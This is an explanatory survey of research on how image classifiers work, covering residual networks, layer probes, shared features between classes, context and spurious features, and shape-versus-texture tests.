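Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested how much each layer depends on the one before by deleting layers from trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. They then deleted single blocks from a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks, leaving the skip connections in place.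 Deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference, and only deleting those that shrink the grid had a modest effect. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

The comparison is a little unfair to VGG, because one layer is a fifteenth of that network, while one block is only a fifty-fourth of the residual network. But removing ten blocks, nearly a fifth of the total, raised the residual network's error rate only from about 6% to about 20%. Removing twenty did severe damage. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it put some later blocks before earlier ones.

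Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the sums. For two blocks:

output = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

In a residual network with two blocks, a signal can go through both, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

Most of these paths are also shorter than the network's depth suggests, with more than 95% going through between 19 and 35 blocks. Almost all of the training signal came through even shorter paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. To test whether these short paths were enough, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that its paths were about as short as these. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically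 significant.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" concludes that a residual network acts like a group of shallower networks that vote. The paths aren't separate networks, though. F₂ takes the sum x + F₁(x) as its input, and because F₂ contains ReLUs, its output generally isn't the sum of its outputs for x and F₁(x) separately. The deletion results show that the network tolerates missing steps, but not what each step contributes.

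### New features or better estimates of old ones?

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that most blocks refine features instead of creating new ones. A residual network has several stages, and the grid and number of channels change only between stages. According to Greff and colleagues, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature and the following blocks improve it, so the level of the features rises only from one stage to the next.

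Their formal version treats a channel's activation aₖ after block k as an estimate of some final value A. The estimate can be noisy, but should be right on average over many images:

average of (aₖ − A) = 0

If this is true for two successive blocks, what the second block adds, F, must also average zero. Greff and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network with four stages. The mean error was close to zero in the first three stages. In the fourth, which has only three blocks, the earlier estimates were too low. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage, as it should if the estimates are improving.

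This evidence is weaker than it looks because it fits Greff and colleagues' account without ruling out others. Nobody can observe the true value of A, and if the last block's output is used in its place, even blocks that made random changes would get closer to it toward the end of the stage. Greff and colleagues also point out that batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, makes it reasonable to assume an average of zero.

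Earlier work by Brian Chu and colleagues followed one channel through the three blocks of ResNet-50's first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the channel most showed three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections. The channel kept roughly the same feature but became more selective, apparently by using more of the surrounding image.

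The refinement account also explains the effects of deleting blocks. When a block is deleted, the next one still receives the same kind of features, only rougher. Deleting a layer from VGG gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training.

Greff and colleagues say that blocks within a stage should not overwrite features, but not every channel fits that account. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) found that in a smaller residual network, some channels carry the input feature straight through a block, some have it overwritten by the block's feature, and the rest end up with a mixture of the two.

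Some of the mixtures are useful. Longon found that in many channels the input carries a small version of a feature and the block adds a larger version of it, so their sum responds to both sizes. This resembles the union of left-facing and right-facing heads in InceptionV1, except that the skip connection does the adding. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), a follow-up, reports evidence that these channels help the network recognize objects at different sizes.

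### How much each layer adds to the answer

Another way to study the steps is to measure how easily a classifier can predict the correct label from each layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations. A probe works like the last layer of InceptionV1, but training it doesn't change the network.

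Researchers averaged each ResNet-50 channel over the spatial grid and trained a probe after every block. Random guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give a 99.9% error rate.

| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Probe error after first block | Probe error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 6 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 3 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

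The error fell at every block except one, where it rose by one point. Training directly optimizes only the final output, so the improvement at the intermediate blocks is a by-product.

Probes in later stages have an advantage because they have more channels to work with, but the number of channels is constant within a stage. Of the total 63-point drop in error, 53 points came within stages and only 10 in the steps between them, so the blocks inside stages account for much of the improvement. In the third stage alone, they cut the error by 26 points. That seems a lot if the blocks only refine existing estimates, though the probes can't distinguish cleaner features from new ones.

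Probe error falls in later layers because they make the label easier to extract with a weighted sum. They can't contain more information about the image than earlier layers, since each layer computes its output entirely from its input. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time.

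A layer can be useful without being trained. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%. A network can also contain layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers with one long skip connection around the first half. It learned to classify digits, but the probes showed no useful signal passing through the bypassed half.

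### Easy images settle early

Averages over a whole dataset hide large differences between images. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a network needs to reach its answer for a single image. At each layer, they found the 30 training images with activations most similar to that image's and took the most common label among them. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer.

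The researchers trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a network without convolutions on four sets of small images. The networks' answers settled in early layers for typical examples of a class, and in later layers for mislabelled or confusing ones. The depth at which an answer settled was similar in repeated training runs and correlated between the two convolutional networks, although only ResNet18 has skip connections. Answers that settled in earlier layers were also more likely to be correct.

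For some images, the later layers replaced a correct vote with a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues looked at 100 CIFAR-10 images whose vote settled in a late layer when the network had not trained on them, but in an early layer when it had. Among the bird photos, those of ostriches followed this pattern. For the 100 images, the vote at layer 4 of ResNet18 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time.

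The result shows that later layers can override strong early evidence for the right answer. It doesn't mean that networks would do better with fewer layers. The researchers chose the images for their unusual prediction depths, which makes a large gap more likely, and they say that good accuracy requires more than reducing prediction depth.

Baldock and colleagues showed the same thing more clearly with false labels. They gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained VGG16 until it had memorized them. The vote for these images tended towards their true class in the earlier layers, then shifted to the false label in the later ones. VGG16 has no skip connections, so later layers can overturn earlier evidence without them.

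The researchers compute the votes, and the network doesn't use them. Layer 4 passes on activations that resemble those for other birds, rather than the label "bird", and later layers can combine these activations in ways that favor a different class.

### Can one layer do the work of twelve?

If the blocks of a stage do similar work, one block used repeatedly should be able to replace them. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues tested this in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (2025) on a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images alone. They grouped consecutive layers with similar activations into phases, then trained one reusable block per phase to reproduce the activations of every layer in that phase.

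With two blocks, the copy reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for the original. With three it reached 83.0%, and a fourth added almost nothing. Replacing a layer in the original model with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using a layer from a different phase made accuracy collapse. This is close to what Greff and colleagues proposed for residual networks, where several layers work at one level before a real change to the next.

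Two details weaken the case. Each block also received a learned code for the layer it was imitating, so it did not perform exactly the same operation every time. Jacobs and colleagues also found that the activations of untrained transformers were even easier to reproduce, which suggests that some of the repetition comes from the architecture rather than from training.

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch that apply a single block 12 or 24 times, with no input indicating the current step (*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*).

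| Width (numbers per patch) | Steps | Accuracy with separate blocks | Accuracy with one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% |

The wider models lost very little accuracy, even though the one with 768 numbers per patch had a tenth as many weights as the version with separate blocks. The narrow model lost ten points of accuracy, and neither more steps nor more attention heads (parallel attention calculations) made up the loss. Separate weights for each layer therefore matter when a model has little room to store intermediate results.

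The repeated block used identical weights at every step but still went through distinct phases, which suggests that depth does more than refine. When Byra and colleagues stopped the 768-wide model after different numbers of steps, its accuracy stayed low for about the first six and then rose sharply. Its attention picked out the object best around the middle of the run and got worse at this while accuracy was still improving. The researchers also generated pictures for three units at successive steps. The early pictures showed mostly simple, repetitive textures, and the later ones showed more structured patterns. Three units are a small sample, but the progression resembles the one from textures to parts in ordinary networks.

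The same weighted sum can thus detect different things when it receives different features. Repeating one operation can both refine an estimate and build a new feature, so these two accounts of depth need not conflict. Researchers are still working out how much the operation needs to vary. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) also replaces the stack with one recurrent block, but gradually changes some of the block's weights with depth.

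The idea that each layer interprets the last is accurate for a plain network such as VGG, where each layer's only input is the previous layer's output. InceptionV1 is similar from module to module, and its curve and dog-head circuits show the process in readable detail. In residual networks and transformers, the idea fits stages or phases better than single layers, because each block works on a total that includes contributions from many earlier blocks, and most blocks change that total only a little. In all of these networks, later layers can override an earlier interpretation. For example, a wheel without a window still gives a car score of 0.8, which other evidence can outweigh in later layers.

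## How can a feature of the wrong animal help the right answer?

In the last layer of InceptionV1, every channel has a separate weight for each of the 1,000 classes. A channel that responds to fur therefore has one weight for fox squirrel, another for Siberian husky and another for fire engine. The logit of class k is

zₖ = wₖ₁a₁ + wₖ₂a₂ + … + wₖₙaₙ + bₖ

where aⱼ is the average activation of channel j, wₖⱼ is the weight from that channel to the class, and bₖ is the class's bias. No channel belongs to a single class.

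Fur and dark round eyes appear on hundreds of the animals in ImageNet, so a detector for either is useful to many classes. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps such shared features in InceptionV1. The researchers collected activations from a million photos, grouped similar ones and generated a picture for the average of each group. In the layer mixed4c, one part of the map shows the eyes, fur and noses of mammals in general. The activations for open water support "seashore", "starfish" and "sea lion". In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe a floppy-ear detector that raises the probability of both "Labrador retriever" and "beagle".

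### Dog against squirrel

Suppose a photo of a dog activates four features. When a researcher generates a picture of one of these features, it looks like a squirrel's eye and cheek. The numbers here are invented, "dog" stands for a single class, and the biases are zero.

| Feature | Activation | Dog weight | Adds to dog | Squirrel weight | Adds to squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
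| Squirrel-like eye and cheek | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Floppy ear | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Dog snout | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Logit | | | 5.3 | | 2.0 |

Between these two classes, softmax gives dog about 96%. The cheek adds 0.6 to the dog logit but 2.4 to the squirrel logit, so it favors squirrel, though the ear and snout outweigh it. Without the cheek, the logits would be 4.7 and −0.4, so dog's lead would grow from 3.3 to 5.1 and its probability to about 99%. Someone who looked only at the dog column would miss this, and might conclude that the network recognized the dog partly by a squirrel's face.

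Fur is misleading in a different way. It adds as much to the dog score as the snout does, but it adds almost as much to the squirrel score, so it contributes only 0.2 to dog's lead over squirrel.

The cheek looks more useful if the main rival is another class, such as ImageNet's class for fur coats. Suppose that class has a weight of 2.5 for fur and zero for the other three features, which gives it a logit of 5.0.

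| | Dog | Fur coat | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the cheek | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| Logit without the cheek | 4.7 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Probability | 42% | 57% | 0.3% |

Now the classifier gets the answer right because of the squirrel-like feature. A fur coat has no eye or cheek, so even a poor match for a dog's eye is good evidence that the photo shows an animal.

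In general, feature j changes dog's lead over class c by (w_dog,j − w_c,j) × aⱼ. The cheek therefore raises dog relative to every class to which it adds less than 0.6 and lowers dog relative to every class to which it adds more. Because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, the sign of the dog weight alone doesn't determine whether a feature helps dog.

A small increase in a feature raises dog's probability if the feature's weight for dog is greater than its average weight across all the classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. With only dog and squirrel, the cheek's average weight is about 0.44, which is above its dog weight of 0.4, so a little more cheek lowers dog's probability. With fur coat included as well, the average falls to about 0.26, so a little more cheek raises dog's probability.

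Saying that a decision "rests on" a feature is therefore incomplete without an alternative for comparison. "Why dog and not squirrel?" and "Why dog and not fur coat?" have different answers for the same photo and network. Attribution methods, which divide up the credit for an answer, also need something to compare it with.

### What each part of the picture adds

Applying the class weights at each of the 49 grid positions and then averaging gives the same logits as averaging first, because the last steps are linear. Karjauv (2026) used this in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* to calculate class scores at every position for five newer ImageNet classifiers.

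Some positions can score highest for the wrong animal without changing the answer. For example, if squirrel beats dog by 6 points at the three positions around the eye, and dog beats squirrel by 4 points at the other 46, dog's average lead is (46 × 4 − 3 × 6) / 49, or about 3.4 points.

Averaging can also hide evidence for the right answer. Karjauv tested the classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The classifiers' accuracy was only 4% to 23%, but the correct class scored highest at one or more positions in 31% to 57% of the photos. This gap exaggerates how often averaging causes these errors, because it is much easier for the correct class to score highest at a single position than on average.

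The scores are also less local than they look. In two of the classifiers, which use attention, the correct class scored highest somewhere in the background in about 90% of ordinary ImageNet photos. When Karjauv covered the object, this share fell to 36% for one classifier and 38% for the other. Much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object through attention.

### A baseball turns a whale into a shark

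If the answer depends on a sum of parts, adding one that doesn't belong should sometimes change it. "Activation Atlas" tested this on InceptionV1 by comparing pairs of similar classes and looking for activations that supported one much more than the other. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side seemed to show white teeth and a pink mouth, or possibly the red stitching on a baseball. In layer mixed5b, the same feature supports several kinds of ball, and it supports "baseball" the most.

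The researchers then pasted a small baseball into a photo of a grey whale. The network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

For example, suppose each point of activation in the stitching feature adds 1 to the shark score, 3 to the baseball score and nothing to the whale score.

| Stitching activation | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top answer |
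|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | Grey whale |
| 2.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 7.5 | Great white shark |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Baseball |

The feature supports baseball three times as strongly as shark, but baseball starts with a much lower score, so at moderate activations the feature's main effect is to raise shark above whale. The squirrel's cheek similarly raised dog above fur coat.

Comparing another pair, "snorkel" and "scuba diver", revealed a feature for something round, shiny and metallic. It mostly supports "steam locomotive", but the network apparently also uses it to detect air tanks. The network distinguished "wok" from "frying pan" partly by the food. Noodles favoured "wok", probably because more of the woks in the training photos had noodles in them.

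The researchers tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't working merely by covering part of the original object. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, noodles worked 45% of the time, and some patches that exploited features with two uses worked up to 93% of the time.

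These rates come from one network and from pairs of classes where the researchers had already spotted something promising. They note that they found no such patch for many of the pairs they compared, and that patches designed by optimization work far more reliably. Still, the researchers chose these patches by looking at pictures of the network's features, and the network's answers often changed as they predicted. That is good evidence that the features affect the answer as the sum implies.

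### Pasting an igloo into a corridor

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made similar predictions from written descriptions of channels. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. They described each channel with a formula of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, whereas Network Dissection matches each channel to a single concept. A search program built each formula one concept at a time and kept the ten best candidates at every step.

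The mean overlap (IoU) with the channels' strongest activations rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for the longest formulas. For example, Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", but the channel's formula covered tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields. This formula raised the channel's overlap from 0.05 to 0.17. Even the better formulas leave much of the channels' behaviour unexplained.

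Mu and Andreas examined 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful combinations sound absurd in words. For example, "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" describes a channel that responds to vertical rails, which had no label in the concept list. A squirrel-like feature in a dog photo could likewise be detecting something ordinary, such as a dark round shape surrounded by short fur.

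Next, they looked for channels with a large weight for some scene and a formula that included something out of place there. They edited photos to match:

- One channel with a large weight for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".
- Pasting a cradle into a street changed the answer to "fire escape".
- Pasting laundry machines onto a forest path changed it to "viaduct".
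- A channel that supported "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

Mu and Andreas don't report an overall success rate, so these examples show that such changes are possible but not how common they are. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, while the cradle was less reliable. Some of the edits also fooled AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, which suggests that those networks had learned the same association from the training photos. The igloo fooled only the network they had studied, so that odd pairing was probably an accident of one training run.

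### Dumbbells with arms

A feature can also support a class because it is part of the object's usual surroundings. In *Inceptionism*, the post behind DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures of classes by gradually changing random noise to increase a network's score for each class. They also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as in real photos. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The post suggests that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

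The pictures show that arms raise the dumbbell score. That makes sense if arms are common in dumbbell photos and rare in photos of competing classes, because training doesn't reward separating the object from the person lifting it. But the pictures don't show that the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor, since the dumbbell alone might be enough for the network to recognize it.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cases where the surroundings alone produce the answer. For each class, they multiplied the activations feeding the last layer by that class's weights, which gives the terms of its logit, and found combinations of terms that varied together across the class's training photos. One person inspected ten combinations per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and a second person checked the results. The two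 agreed on 322 features in 233 classes where the generated picture mainly showed something other than the labelled object.

To confirm the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues found real photos of an object's usual surroundings without the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", though ImageNet has a class for bees.

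Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photos for each of 100 features and tested many more classifiers. They measured how well each classifier's probability for a class separated real members of the class from photos of its surroundings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A vision transformer trained on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850. The same kind of model scored 0.917 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, including ones for bird feeders and eucalyptus. Because the researchers selected photos that had already fooled at least two of four classifiers, the scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

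In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the right object is also present. They trained CLIP, an image-and-text model, further on ImageNet and checked which unrelated concepts each class's weights had moved towards. To test these associations, they generated 1,000 pictures of each scene and checked by hand that the pictures showed the intended content.

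| Animal | Addition | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong answer it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |

The peafowl result is the clearest, because almost all the errors were in the predicted class and the pictures contained no fire truck. With the Bernese mountain dog, about half the answers were neither the dog nor the lobster. ImageNet also has a class for carbonara, so some of these other answers may be fair descriptions of the pasta.

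Other ImageNet models made the same mistake at very different rates. With firefighters in the picture, AlexNet recognized the peafowl 4.6% of the time, ResNet-50 30.1% and the transformer Swin-B 81.5%.

### How much do surroundings matter overall?

Researchers chose those examples because they were likely to go wrong. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the effect of background more systematically, using 35 models that included convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. They erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet photos and filled the gap with plausible background. Six representative models still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. When the models saw only the object, on a plain or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on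 the original photos. Objects therefore provide most of the evidence, but their surroundings also contribute.

Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects into other classes' backgrounds. They measured how different two classes are by comparing their weights in the last layer, averaged over ten classifiers:

distance = 1 − (cosine of the angle between the two classes' weights)

Two classes are close if the same features count for both. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest, and it fell in all 35 models. The drop remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position. But a minority of backgrounds had the opposite effect, and nobody yet knows why. These were more often scenes with people or human-made things.

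Karjauv's measurements also show an effect of context. After he covered the object, the correct class still scored highest in at least one of the remaining positions in 25% to 38% of photos. But the cover makes the picture look strange, which can itself affect the scores. In one photo of a garden spider, covering the spider changed the top class on parts of the web from "spider web" to "garden spider". When Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator instead, those parts stayed "spider web" until he put the same cover over the empty web.

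### When is shared evidence a fault?

With two classes, the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds that softmax gives. Dog's lead of 3.3 over squirrel means odds of about 27 to 1. The cheek reduces the lead by 1.8, which divides the odds by about six. If the features were independent within each class, that would be the right adjustment for a cheek six times as common in squirrel photos as in dog photos. Real features overlap, so training has to find weights that work in combination, but the principle is similar. A shared feature is sound evidence if its weights reflect how often it appears with each class in the photos the network will have to label.

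The bird feeder becomes misleading when the classifier sees photos from outside ImageNet. Feeders were clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photos, and Neuhaus and colleagues say they appeared in no other class. A feeder is therefore excellent evidence of a hummingbird in ImageNet, but garden feeders usually have no hummingbird nearby. The weight that helped during training then causes errors that testing on more ImageNet photos won't reveal.

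What counts as an error also depends on the available labels. None of the 1,000 classes is correct for an empty feeder, and "hummingbird" is arguably a better guess than most. If there are bees on the feeder, "hummingbird" is wrong because "bee" is one of the classes.

Removing contextual evidence can also lower accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues removed from the logits the positive contributions of the features they had found. In the network they had used to find those features, the score for separating objects from surroundings rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on photos labelled "balance beam" or "puck" in which cropping had cut out the object, leaving only the surroundings as evidence. The network had been right to use them if the aim was to match the label.

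Body parts are usually safer evidence than surroundings, because a dog has the same eyes and fur wherever it goes. Classes can share these features without harm if other features tell the classes apart. For example, if an ordinary squirrel photo scores 2.0 for fur, 4.0 for the eye and cheek, and 0 for the ear and snout, the invented dog and squirrel weights give squirrel a score of 7.8 and dog 3.2.

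If someone pastes a dog's floppy ear and snout into that photo, each with an activation of 1.0, dog wins by 6.3 to 6.0. That would be a mistake if the parts were stuck onto the squirrel's head, but a reasonable answer if they belonged to a dog sitting beside it. The four activations are the same in both cases, so the last layer could distinguish the cases only if some earlier feature responded to how the parts were arranged. Networks called BagNets classify many photos correctly with hardly any information about arrangement.

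## Does the network notice where the parts are?

A classifier could recognize a dog in a photo by its parts, such as ears and a snout, or by their surface, such as short brown fur. It could also use their arrangement, with the snout below the eyes and the head at one end of the body. Psychologists call recognition that depends on arrangement configural processing. These three cues nearly always occur together in ordinary photos, so a correct label is weak evidence of which ones the network used. Researchers have to make pictures that separate the cues, and they still disagree about how well those pictures do so.

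### Counting parts without placing them

One way to find out how much arrangement matters is to build a network that can't use it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which take no input from neighbouring positions. This limited the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. They called these networks BagNets, after the "bag of words" method, which classifies a text by counting its words regardless of order.

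A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small patch and turns them into a score for every class. The logit of class k is the average of its patch scores:

zₖ = (sₖ(patch 1) + sₖ(patch 2) + … + sₖ(patch P)) / P

Shuffling the patches changes the order of the terms but not the total. No unit in a BagNet relates two parts more than 33 pixels apart. InceptionV1 also averages over positions just before its last layer, but by then each unit can draw on a much larger area, so it could respond to an ear and a muzzle in the right places.

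With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, this rose to 87.6%. The highest-scoring patches show where this accuracy came from. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up like a trophy. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers. In a photo of a cleaver, the edges of some cucumber pieces looked enough like apples that the network labeled the photo "Granny Smith". VGG-16 also misclassified that photo.

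BagNets show that a network can label most ImageNet photos without using the arrangement of their parts. To test whether ordinary networks also ignore it, Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm that scrambles a photo into a texture while roughly preserving the statistics of its local features. People find many of the scrambled images hard to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons researchers did not fully understand, so this result applies only to VGG.

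Another test, which can include the deeper networks, is to cover several patches of an image at once. If a network simply adds up separate pieces of evidence, this should change a logit by the sum of the changes from covering each patch alone. By the same logic, a picture of five loose wheels would be better evidence for "bike" than a photo of a real bicycle. In VGG-16, patches more than about 30 pixels apart had almost independent effects, but they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

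Brendel and Bethge also covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important, which together made up about an eighth of the image. When the 17-pixel BagNet chose the squares, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15, compared with 0.37 for the much deeper ResNet-152. They take this as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships, but it could also mean that ResNet-152 finds more evidence in the uncovered parts of the image.

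### A cat in elephant skin

In the same year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published what became the standard test of whether networks classify images by shape or texture. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the manner of another, to give an object from one class the texture of another class. A typical image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The test set contains 1,200 such images in 16 categories.

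People choose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70% to 80% of cases (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*). When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on restyled photos, in which texture no longer predicted the label, the networks chose the shape much more often.

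A cat in elephant skin still has its ears on top of its head, so the test can't measure how much a network uses arrangement. Nicholas Baker and James Elder (2022) came closer by using silhouettes, which have no surface detail. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, mirrored one half and rejoined the two, so the head and back might face left while the legs and belly face right. This preserves nearly every local curve of the outline, but the halves no longer belong together. Doshi and colleagues describe the lower half as mirrored, while Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, describes the upper half. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because the two versions are mirror images of each other.

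People recognized these "Frankenstein" animals much less often than intact ones, but the convolutional networks were not sensitive to how the halves fitted together. Turning the silhouettes upside down, however, impaired the networks' recognition even more than people's. Samet suggests that the networks were relying on curves at particular places in the image, which inversion disrupts.

The effect on people varied widely between silhouettes. Samet used the same shapes to study brain responses, and grouped nine animals by how much the operation had lowered people's recognition of them. Accuracy fell by 34% on average in the strongly affected group and by about 1% in the weakly affected group. Doshi and colleagues point out that the operation does nothing to a symmetrical shape, which would include a turtle seen from above. Silhouettes are also unlike the photos these networks trained on, so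 a network might fail to use the arrangement of parts in a black outline and still use the arrangement of eyes, ears and fur.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the texture-versus-shape test:

- The textures carry colour and bits of shape with them. In an image of a boat with the texture of a chair, some of the chair's contours are still there.
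- Style transfer paints the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across the whole picture gets far more of it for the texture's class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Doshi and colleagues found independent support for the criticism about backgrounds. When they used images with the texture around the object masked out and the object itself unchanged, the networks' shape scores rose about as much as they did after training on restyled photos.

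Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice measures the wrong thing. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it could do perfectly well without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photos in each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of every photo:

- coarse shuffling, which cuts the photo into a 3×3 grid and mixes up the pieces;
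- fine shuffling, which does the same with a 6×6 grid, so that each piece is about 37 pixels wide;
- smoothing, with a filter that blurs fine detail but keeps strong edges;
- conversion to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then picked a category from a list of names instead of icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photo. Each score is the accuracy on the altered photos divided by the accuracy on the originals.

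| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

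The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when small patches of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts.

The comparison between cues is less reliable than it appears, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured them at nearly the same settings and found that smoothing left about half of the texture, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed four-fifths of the texture might have done far more damage. Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer, and it partly supports the older finding. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%, so that network did depend on surface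 detail much more than people do.

The 28% also reflects the effects of cutting up the image, not just the loss of arrangement. A 6×6 grid cuts through eyes and muzzles and creates hard edges that no training photo contains. BagNets classify most images correctly from patches no wider than 33 pixels, so the shuffled 37-pixel pieces ought to contain plenty of evidence. But a BagNet looks at overlapping patches all over an intact photo, so some of them nearly always contain the whole eye. The basic ResNet-50 either needed structures larger than the pieces or couldn't cope with the cuts.

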